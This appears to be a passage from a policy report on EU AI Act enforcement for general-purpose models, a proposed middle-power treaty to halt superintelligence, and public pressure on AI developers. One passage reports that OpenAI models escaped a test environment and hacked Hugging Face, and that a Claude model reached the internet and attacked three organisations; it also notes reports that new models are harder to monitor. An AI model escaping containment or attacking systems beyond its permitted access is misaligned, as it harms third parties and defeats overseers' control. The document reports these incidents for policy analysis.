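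The chapter also requires companies to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is effective, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. These four responsibilities are similar to the four layers of control in the White House Accord, which Meta signed a year after refusing to sign the Code.

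The Code does not limit what a model can do, and companies set their own thresholds for acceptable risk. In Downs and colleagues' terms, it was fairly shallow for the leading American developers, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had all published final or draft safety frameworks before the Code was finished. The larger change was that a regulator could now ask whether the companies were following their frameworks.

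### Who signed

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code. They include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft from the United States; Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha from Europe; and Cohere from Canada.

xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright rules were "clearly over-reach," according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Google signed everything but warned that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences.

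Meta's objection was broader. ITPro reported that Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act." Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list either. They probably have less European business to protect than their American competitors, and so less to gain from signing.

### What refusal changes

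A company that does not sign the Code has the same duties under the Act as a signatory and faces the same maximum fine, 3 percent of its annual sales. A signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, but a non-signatory must "demonstrate compliance through other means," according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. xAI has to do this for transparency and copyright but not for safety.

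The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A large company with many lawyers can manage without these benefits. The EU loses little when such a company refuses to sign, since the law still applies to it.

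### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if these fail, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Until then its approach had been "very cooperative," writes Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

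The Commission sent its information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that most of the questions were about copyright and went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to reply.

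In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

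*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the replies.

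It is too early to tell whether signatories behave better than other companies. The Commission has not named the companies that failed to publish their training summaries, so outsiders cannot check how many of them had signed the Code. Both companies that may face investigation are signatories, but Borak's report also mentions a hacking incident involving a Meta model. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents themselves. Companies that disclose more give regulators more to ask about, so comparing the number of investigations could make the more open companies look worse.

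The AI Office may also have too few people to check what companies tell it. Before enforcement began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the policy group Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. In November, Pour Demain and other groups wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked for the means to verify them. Virkkunen said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that the EU plans to expand its capacity to test models by 2027, especially for cybersecurity risks.

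A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus delayed other parts of the Act. Rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in hiring, were postponed from August 2026 to December 2027, and similar rules for AI inside regulated products now start in August 2028. The Omnibus did not change the AI Office's powers over model developers, but it added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the Commission had already opened an investigation into X in January over such images from its Grok tool, under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

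### One standard or several

European rules affect people elsewhere if a company finds it easier to follow them everywhere than to treat Europe separately. In 2018, for example, Microsoft gave its customers worldwide the main rights in the EU's new data protection law.

A company can also make a European version of its product or withhold the product from Europe. In 2024 Apple began letting iPhone users in the EU install apps from rival stores, as a new competition law required, but kept its restrictions in most other countries. The same year, Meta withheld its new image-processing Llama models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation, mainly the rules on using personal data for training. The AI Act's safety duties have not yet produced an equally clear example of any of these responses.

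*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises a disagreement about which response is most likely. It credits Christoph with the argument that companies can limit compliance to one region more easily with AI rules than they could with data protection law. Companies had to rebuild their data systems to meet the European privacy standard, and then had little reason to run a weaker system elsewhere. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full documentation. Iradukunda argues the opposite about the Code, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and a separate model for each market would be expensive.

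Each argument seems right about different duties. A company cannot protect only the European copy of a model from theft, because a copy stolen in California is just as dangerous. The results of a test for dangerous abilities also apply wherever the company sells the same model. But a company can easily send its reports only to European regulators, and it could filter dangerous requests more strictly for European users alone.

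The EU's leverage also depends on how much a rule costs companies. A company will generally comply if that costs less than giving up its European profits. Testing a model and writing reports cost little by comparison. A rule that made a developer delay a model by six months while its rivals went ahead might cost more than leaving Europe, especially if the delay also applied to the rest of the world. The EU can therefore use access to its market more effectively to make companies test and disclose than to make them stop.

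The home government can also weaken this leverage by deciding who may use a model, because the threat to close a market has little effect if the company is not allowed to sell the model there. In June 2026 Anthropic cut access to two powerful models to comply with an American national security order, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026).

### Models that nobody sells in Europe

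The Act's duties apply only when a company puts a model on the European market. The Act would therefore do little to stop a developer from training a dangerous model in Texas and using it only for its own research, even if the model later escaped and harmed Europeans.

The July incidents are an early test of this limit because they happened during testing and the Act exempts research. Lawyers told reporters in October that the exemption leaves the Commission without authority over such tests. But Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the case think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

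Even if the Commission is right, its power may cover only the testing of models that a company sells or plans to sell in Europe. That would still include a good deal, since developers usually want to sell their best models eventually. But it would leave out a model that a company used only internally, perhaps to speed up work on its next model.

### American pressure on the EU

The US government opposed these rules before most of them took effect. In February 2025, Donald Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American companies. In April, the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the draft Code. When the Commission published the first list of signatories in August, the administration accused it of forcing American companies to sign, as Bertuzzi reported. Later that month, Trump threatened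 new tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that kept such digital rules.

The pressure became more targeted that December, after the Commission fined X under the Digital Services Act. The US trade representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named possible targets, including Mistral. The State Department also barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the United States. Like China's pressure on Airbus over aviation emissions, the trade threat could turn European companies against their own governments' policy.

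American pressure may have contributed to the delays in the AI Omnibus, but many European companies had also asked for them. The pressure has not stopped the EU from enforcing the rules on models. In October, a little over two months after gaining its enforcement powers, the Commission sent formal questions to two of America's most important AI companies. It has not yet fined anyone, and a large fine would be a much better test of whether it can withstand retaliation.

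European officials are also trying to reach an agreement with the United States, after failing to win Trump over. According to Uuk, the Financial Times reported in November that the EU was renewing its push for a global AI pact after Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said working with Congress offered an opening but would take time.

### Leicht's objection

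Anton Leicht, a policy analyst who writes about AI and middle powers, doubts that these countries should try to regulate frontier development. As Schwab and colleagues describe his argument, middle powers' rules never had more than a marginal effect on it and are now counterproductive. He thinks the AI Act has faltered because the EU keeps delaying it and may lack the political strength to enforce it against leading developers. Extraterritorial technology rules used to work partly because few politicians paid attention to them, but the American government now regards control over its AI industry as a strategic necessity.

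Leicht also thinks middle powers are losing influence because AI disrupts their economies while most of the profits go elsewhere. He recommends that they focus on how people and businesses use AI within their borders.

Schwab and colleagues tested this sceptical view by cataloguing what middle powers had adopted. They searched 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, for rules on assessing serious risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting incidents. France and Canada were borderline middle powers because Mistral and Cohere build general-purpose models but seem to use less computing power than the survey's threshold for a frontier model.

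Sixteen of the 20 had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 percent of all the provisions were in binding law. Rules against harmful conduct were nearly four times as common as rules about what a model can do, so most governments could act only after someone had misused a model. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on what they found. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

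The survey supports Leicht's view that middle powers do not constrain frontier developers much at present. But it is weak evidence that they cannot, because outside the EU they have hardly tried. Most of their binding rules already cover how people use AI, which is roughly where he wants them to concentrate. The July incidents show a weakness in that approach, because the models attacked other organisations during the developers' own tests, where rules for customers would not have helped.

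Leicht's claim about delay is also only partly right. The Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk uses, but the duties for model developers and the power to enforce them took effect on schedule. His claim about political strength is better supported, since the Commission has so far only asked questions.

The survey did not measure whether regulation has become counterproductive, which is harder to judge. Europeans did lose access to some of Meta's models, at least for a time, and American threats could do them much more harm. But Anthropic cut off access in June because of American policy, and the EU could not have prevented that by repealing the AI Act. Middle powers without any rules would still depend on foreign developers and would have less right to ask what those developers were doing.

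Other governments could strengthen the EU's position by adopting the same duty to evaluate advanced models. A developer that left the European market to avoid the duty would then have to leave several others as well, and Washington would have to threaten more of its allies at once.

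## A proposed coalition to stop superintelligence without the United States or China

A group of AI safety researchers has proposed a treaty under which middle powers would ban the development of superintelligence and penalise any country that kept developing it, including the United States and China. The proposal is far more ambitious than European AI rules, which mostly require developers to test their models and report the results, and which apply only to companies that want European customers.

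The proposers argue that a middle power can neither win a race to superintelligence nor stop one on its own. It can ally itself with one of the leaders and hope that the winner respects its sovereignty, but the proposers call this strategy the "Vassal's Wager" and think it is a bad bet. If the winner lost control of its AI, its allies would suffer with everyone else. If it kept control, its lead would probably keep growing, because AI that could do the important parts of AI research would speed up the development of its successors. Nuclear-armed rivals can deter each other for decades, but the proposers fear that this race would have a single winner, with no need to keep its promises to an ally.

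### How the penalties would work

Members would accept limits on their own AI development and let inspectors check compliance. For these limits, the proposal refers to a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superintelligence built with today's methods would cause human extinction. The proposal itself is about how to make other countries accept such limits.

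Some penalties would apply to every country outside the agreement. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to these countries and would restrict imports of their AI services. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly limits members' trade in certain chemicals with non-parties.

The treaty would also define a series of red lines in AI research and set a penalty for outsiders that crossed each one. As an outsider's research became more dangerous, all members would move together from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then to a broad embargo and finally to complete economic isolation. Outsiders would know what to expect, and any retaliation would, in theory, fall on the whole coalition rather than only on the member that acted first.

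In extreme cases, members would recognise the most dangerous research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, which would let them claim a right of self-defence.

The proposers hope that economic pressure would be enough if the coalition formed early. Each new member would make staying out more expensive, and eventually either the United States or China could seriously harm the other's economy by joining. If China joined a coalition of the EU and India, for example, the members would have about 38 percent of world GDP, compared with about a quarter for the United States. But China would have to stop its own frontier development to gain this advantage, and would have to trust the coalition to restrain the United States.

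### Which countries could start it

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of both world GDP and world population. That is about $25.6 trillion, on the International Monetary Fund's estimates for 2026, and roughly 1.7 billion people. Until it took effect, governments could show that they were willing to take part without giving up much or provoking anyone.

| Possible founding members | Share of world GDP | Approximate share of population | Enough? |
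|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 18% | 5% | No |
| EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| EU and India | 21% | 23% | Yes |
| The six in the second row, plus Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Türkiye | 37% | 22% | Yes |
| India, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea, Australia, Brazil, Mexico and Indonesia | 20.2% | 29% | Barely |
| Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan | 7% | 3% | No |

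The population condition is harder for America's rich allies to meet, because they have plenty of money but less than half the people they need. The EU and India could start the agreement by themselves. But India would be an unusual founder, since it has not joined the International Criminal Court or the treaties banning landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. Without India, the rich countries would need to recruit several large developing countries, most of which have little AI industry and would want something in return for joining.

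The threshold is also flawed in design because it measures size rather than control over the chip supply chain. The four places in the last row of the table are among the most important to chip production, yet together they fall far short of it. The Netherlands has about 1 percent of world GDP, so the agreement could easily take effect without it, leaving members without control over the machines that make advanced chips. The ozone treaty's threshold was based on consumption of the chemicals the treaty controlled. An AI treaty could similarly require the main chip-producing countries to ratify before it takes effect, although this would give each of them a veto.

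### Why MIRI wants the United States and China to lead

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains MIRI's draft treaty, which relies on a coalition led by the United States and China, the two countries this plan leaves out. Members of that coalition could not train a model with more than 10^24 calculations and would need approval for anything above 10^22. The stricter duties in the EU's AI Act begin at 10^25, ten times the treaty's limit.

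Members would also have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. MIRI's *Summary* compares that much computing power to a well-funded university lab's cluster. Members would have to restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, too. These commitments are deep in Downs and colleagues' sense, even for a country that hosts no leading developer.

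Scher and colleagues put the United States and China at the centre because a halt without them would cause so little delay. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but nobody restrained the rest of the world, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. By the same reasoning, a halt by middle powers alone would cause no delay, since the leaders are already ahead. The middle-power plan therefore depends entirely on the pressure it puts on others.

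Another reason is that neither country would take anyone else's word that its rival had stopped, so the draft lets each of them check with its own intelligence services. The draft also makes them the first members of an Executive Council, which decides by consensus and can amend the treaty without the agreement of the treaty's other members. This suits the two governments whose consent matters most, but other countries would be joining a treaty they cannot change.

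MIRI's draft could work without every country joining, as long as those outside are weak. Members would deny them chips and chip-making equipment, ban their AI services, and offer them supervised computing power if they joined. MIRI also argues that the chips a non-member already has would gradually break down or become obsolete. This approach would work much less well against the United States and China, which start with far more chips than anyone else. The middle-power coalition would also have to rewrite some of the rules it wants to borrow, because MIRI's draft requires American and Chinese inspectors to approve larger training runs on site.

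Neither the United States nor China is close to leading such a coalition. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang, 2026) reports that Chinese officials pushed back against calls for a slowdown, while Chinese technology and policy experts, much like their American counterparts, were sceptical but did not reject the idea. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes another plan that depends on a "verified slowdown" by both countries, which would stretch the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade. According to The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), Trump, Xi and Putin agreed on nothing significant when they met in Shenzhen in November.

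MIRI's treaty would probably work better than the middle-power one if the United States and China both wanted it, and the middle-power plan is meant to make them want it.

### What the coalition could withhold

The production of advanced chips depends on a few companies in countries that might join the coalition. MIRI lists ASML in the Netherlands, TSMC in Taiwan, and SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea as the main ones. How useful each would be depends on how soon losing its products would hurt and whether its government could withstand the consequences of cutting them off.

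**Dutch lithography machines.** ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on chips. If it stopped selling new ones, a chip shortage might not appear for a year or two, because chipmakers take many months to install and tune each machine and the existing ones would keep working. Withholding spare parts and engineers would have an effect much sooner. ASML earned about €6.5 billion from servicing and upgrading its machines in 2024, almost a quarter of its sales, which suggests they need a lot of maintenance.

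Most of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines are in Taiwan and South Korea, which the coalition would want as members. The direct targets would be factories in the United States. China would be affected less because the Netherlands has not let ASML sell it these machines since 2019, though China still depends on the company's older models.

The United States could also retaliate by stopping ASML from finishing the machines that the Netherlands was threatening to withhold. An ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source for the machines, and American export rules cover some foreign equipment that contains American technology.

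The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the leading AI chips, in only a couple of plants, according to MIRI. If it stopped shipping to American companies, their supply of new chips would shrink within weeks and nearly disappear within months. TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, but most of its production is still in Taiwan. A halt in shipments would be the coalition's strongest leverage, but also the leverage it is least likely to get. Taiwan depends on American arms and support to deter a Chinese invasion, and TSMC earned about 70 percent of its 2024 revenue from customers in North America.

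Taiwan's legal status is also an obstacle. Most countries do not recognise it as a state, and few would risk China's anger by signing a treaty with it. Taiwan could perhaps take part as a separate customs territory, as it does in the World Trade Organization.

AI chips need a fast type of memory that only the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make in quantity. If South Korea stopped exporting it, AI chip production would fall within months, as manufacturers used up their stocks. Micron could not quickly replace two larger rivals, and it makes much of its advanced memory in Taiwan and Japan. Stopping exports would be difficult for South Korea because it relies on the United States for protection against North Korea.

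Even a complete cut-off would leave developers with the chips they already have. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year as methods improve. On that trend, a developer that could never buy another chip could in two years train a model that would need nine times as many chips today. It would still progress, but more slowly than before, because it would lose the benefit of new hardware. Having fewer chips for experiments might also slow the improvement of its methods.

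Countries outside the coalition would respond to the shortage by trying to make their own chips. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that American export controls strengthened the Chinese government's belief that it should not rely on any other power for critical technology. The United States would respond to a foreign chip embargo in much the same way, and it already has Nvidia, Micron, Intel and TSMC's Arizona plants to build on. The embargo would be most useful for the first few years, before new factories opened.

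### Foreign customers and data centres

A ban on AI services from outside the coalition would reduce developers' sales from the day it started. About half of Alphabet's and Microsoft's revenue comes from outside the United States, but most of that is from advertising, office software and other products that the ban might not cover, and the coalition would include only some of those foreign markets. Anthropic said in 2025 that nearly 80 percent of consumer use of its Claude models was outside the United States, but many users pay nothing, so its share of foreign revenue may be quite different.

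The ban could still hurt developers more than these figures suggest. They need investors to pay for their data centres, and investors expect sales around the world. A developer that could no longer sell in Europe and India might have to borrow on worse terms or build less.

However, the ban would free the chips that had been serving customers in the coalition, and a developer could use them for training. Businesses in the coalition would also lose access to the best models, while their competitors elsewhere would keep it.

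The US government has already shown that it will give up foreign sales when it thinks security requires it. According to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026), the government issued an order in June 2026 cutting off Anthropic's foreign users, less than two weeks after the company had extended access to its Mythos model to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. The government also restricted OpenAI's newest model. It later lifted both restrictions, but a government willing to impose them even briefly may fear an import ban less than the companies do.

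Data centres give the coalition less leverage. Europe hosts only about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Member governments could switch off or take over the data centres on their territory, but the leading developers would still have nearly all of their training capacity in their home countries.

### Pressure on one member at a time

Collective retaliation would be easier to promise than to organise, because the United States could deal with coalition members one at a time. It could offer South Korea a better trade deal, threaten to stop sharing intelligence with the Netherlands, or cut off one country's access to American models. Each target would have to decide whether to accept a large loss for a benefit that it shared with the rest of the world.

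One of the proposers agreed that this is a good objection and that the first version of the plan did not address it. He suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. He also thought governments would be hard to tempt if they were convinced that superintelligence would end their independence even in the best case, since no trade deal could make up for that.

The reply about conviction is the better of the two, and Kelley's findings on the International Criminal Court give it some support. But the governments that resisted American pressure then risked losing some military aid, while a member of this coalition could risk its defence against Russia, China or North Korea. Conviction would also have to last through elections in dozens of countries.

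Heavy penalties for defection would make governments more reluctant to join, especially those with the most to lose. Compensation might do more to hold the coalition together. For example, a fund could pay ASML or TSMC for lost sales and help any member under American sanctions. The Court's members have not managed to agree on anything similar, even though the Court is a much smaller institution.

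The EU would also have trouble acting in unison, because its sanctions need the unanimous agreement of 27 governments and any one of them could block the next penalty. The coalition could avoid this if the EU approved the whole sequence of penalties when it joined, but some governments would resist giving up that much control in advance.

### Racing to beat the penalties

A treaty with a public entry threshold would give the United States and China time to prepare. They could buy chips early, store spare parts and speed up their most ambitious projects. In the worst case, the proposal would accelerate the race before slowing it. Members could reduce this risk by limiting chip exports during negotiations, but they would then expose themselves to retaliation before the coalition was large enough to protect them.

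Making a treaty also takes time. The landmine ban took effect 29 months after Canada's invitation to negotiate, and the nuclear ban took effect 49 months after the UN vote that launched negotiations. At those speeds, an AI treaty begun in January 2027 would take effect in mid-2029 or early 2031. Restrictions on chips would need months or years more to have much effect. Scher and colleagues, writing in late 2025, cited expert forecasts that AI would automate AI research between 2028 and 2033. Even if those forecasts are right, the coalition could easily be too late.

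The proposers also concede that once a superpower believes superintelligence is close, it may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance at total victory, and that even complete economic isolation may not stop it. Trade penalties work by making an activity unprofitable, and a government that expects to dominate the world is not thinking about profit. When pressed on this, one of the proposers replied that economic measures could at least slow the leading programmes while middle powers prepared to deter them militarily. So the later governments act, the more the plan relies on force instead of trade penalties.

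### The danger of war

The claimed right of self-defence is the weakest part of the proposal. Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs," and many lawyers accept some right to act against an imminent attack. Training an AI model is neither an armed attack nor an imminent one. Members can agree to call it an attack, but a treaty cannot take away the rights of a country that has not joined. The United States or China would treat a strike on one of its data centres as the start of a war.

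MIRI's draft has a similar clause, which allows a member to sabotage, seize or destroy AI hardware as a last resort, provided the action is proportionate, publicly justified and ends when the threat does. Other members promise not to regard this as aggression. Scher and colleagues argue that stating this openly strengthens deterrence and makes the limits clearer to everyone. Their precedents are the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. In each case, stronger countries attacked a weaker one that had no nuclear weapons, whereas the middle-power plan would require weaker countries to act against stronger, nuclear-armed ones.

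Some strategists think that such attacks are likely with or without a treaty. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines a forecast by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that great powers would use cyberattacks or even missiles to stop a rival from building superintelligence first. If they are right, agreed red lines could make war less likely because each side would know what the other would not tolerate. This is a good argument for red lines between the United States and China, but a much weaker one for a coalition whose only nuclear-armed members might be Britain, France and India, none of which would plausibly risk nuclear war to stop a training run.

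Cyber sabotage is a more believable threat, since several middle powers have capable intelligence services and could deny involvement. But secret sabotage fits poorly with a plan whose penalties are supposed to be open, predictable and collective.

### How members would leave

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studied how a treaty of this kind should end. He examined the exit terms of earlier treaties, including nuclear, naval, biological weapons and climate treaties, and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty once its goal was met. The terms mainly dealt with countries that wanted to leave early. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and later tested nuclear weapons, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

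Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have all signed a treaty limiting training. He recommends that it last five years, during which a new organisation would work out what evidence of safety should be enough to relax the limit. If members could not agree on its conditions by then, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

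Finke includes that early exit only because a country outside the treaty might catch up. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months, so members would have time to respond before a newcomer overtook them. If no outsider could build frontier AI, he would not allow withdrawal at all. His notice period is fairly short. Only about 28 percent of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites had a shorter one.

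A coalition without the United States or China would start out behind countries that hadn't joined. Its members would be more likely to leave to escape sanctions or regain access to American models than to protect a lead. If they could withdraw with four months' notice, Washington could easily bargain with them one by one. A longer notice period would help, particularly for the export controls on chips and machines.

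MIRI's draft has a much tougher exit clause. The agreement would last indefinitely, and a member would have to give 12 months' notice to leave. During that year, it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, and it could still be attacked afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. Most countries would lose some data centres, but Taiwan and South Korea would lose their most valuable industry, so their governments would need to be almost certain before joining that they would never want to leave. The landmine ban's limit on wartime withdrawal may have driven some members out early, and MIRI's harsher clause could keep the most important countries from joining.

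### What middle powers may prefer

Most advice to middle powers, including Leicht's, is about getting or using advanced AI, not stopping it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) holds that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but that together they can keep some real choice.

Winter-Levy argues that the best strategy depends on how fast the most advanced models improve and how far they stay ahead of cheap or open alternatives. These two factors give four scenarios. In "Chokepoint World," progress is fast and the gap is large. A few American developers have systems that nobody can copy, and the US government has the means and the motive to decide which foreigners may use them. The other three, "Tiered Access," "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage," have slower progress, a smaller gap, or both.

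He thinks controlling part of the supply chain would be useful in almost all of these futures, and most useful in the ones where AI threatens middle powers most. That supports the coalition's interest in ASML and the Korean memory makers, but he wants countries to use their position to make sure the United States keeps supplying them.

Forethought suggests other ways to secure access: hosting developers' data centres in return for guaranteed use of their models, adopting AI so widely that cutting a country off becomes expensive, and buying shares in the companies. Each would give middle powers some influence over developers, but also more to lose by joining the coalition, since they would be banning services their economies relied on and reducing the value of their own investments.

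Fast progress with a large gap is also when the coalition's proposers most want governments to act. The Netherlands and South Korea would then have their greatest bargaining power, and the United States would have strong reasons to offer them privileged access in exchange for uninterrupted supplies. A government that accepted would have to break that agreement to join an embargo.

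## Whether public pressure can reach an AI company

The middle-power coalition would need governments willing to cut off trade. Campaigners have a tool that is easier to use, stigma, and have begun to aim it at AI companies directly. A company can ignore disapproval unless someone it depends on starts to act differently, which for a leading developer means its customers, staff, investors, insurers or home government. Textron stopped making cluster bombs only after its American orders had ended and politics threatened its foreign sales. For AI, the question is whether any of these groups has withheld something from a developer because of its conduct.

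### The call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories on the first day, including Prince Harry and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) also lists Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security advisor Susan Rice, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and five Nobel laureates. The total later passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit.

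No leading developer stopped. The signatories had not agreed on what they would do if companies refused their demand, so the companies faced no consequences for refusing.

By June 2026 the companies' language had moved closer to the campaigners'. Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that within two weeks both companies published papers urging a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to go public. The statement may have made such papers easier to publish. Anthropic's own explanation was that its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of its code and that AI might soon be able to build its own successors.

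Customers showed no sign of leaving. ChatGPT had just over 800 million weekly users in the month of the statement, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the company's total at 1.2 billion in September 2026.

### Two kinds of promise

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy went some way towards what campaigners wanted by committing the company to hold back a model if its safeguards were not good enough for what the model could do. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause on its own, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe." Zvi Mowshowitz, in his review of the change, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic now binds itself only while it is in the lead, and could change its mind even then.

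Anthropic has a serious argument. A company that pauses alone loses customers and influence, and a less careful developer may build the dangerous model anyway. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. Keeping it had since come to require a greater sacrifice. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and the faster race becomes a reason to loosen them again. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, was less charitable, saying the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

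At about the same time, Anthropic kept two narrower promises by refusing to let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In response, the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk." Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then signed an open letter urging their companies to resist the same pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had turned down.

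OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon, then added wording against the surveillance of Americans after users and staff complained. Claude briefly became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. This is probably the best recent evidence that staff and customers can change what a leading developer does, but the change was modest. The Pentagon still found a supplier, and the government punished the company that had refused. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September.

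### Employees and chief executives ask for a slowdown

AI researchers are scarce and expensive to replace, so staff ought to have more leverage than any other group. On 28 July 2026 they used it in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government, not their employers, to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). On the first day, 1,134 people at companies building frontier models signed it (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*). Willison (2026) later put the number at 1,324.

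The letter's signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter puts little pressure on company leaders who signed it themselves, and no signatory promised to stop work if the tools never became available. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company and said it expected that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future."

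That point came less than seven weeks later, at least in what the companies said. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives," according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On 12 September Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for a global slowdown and independent auditors. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him on social media, according to Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. It took nine hours for the four biggest developers to agree, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

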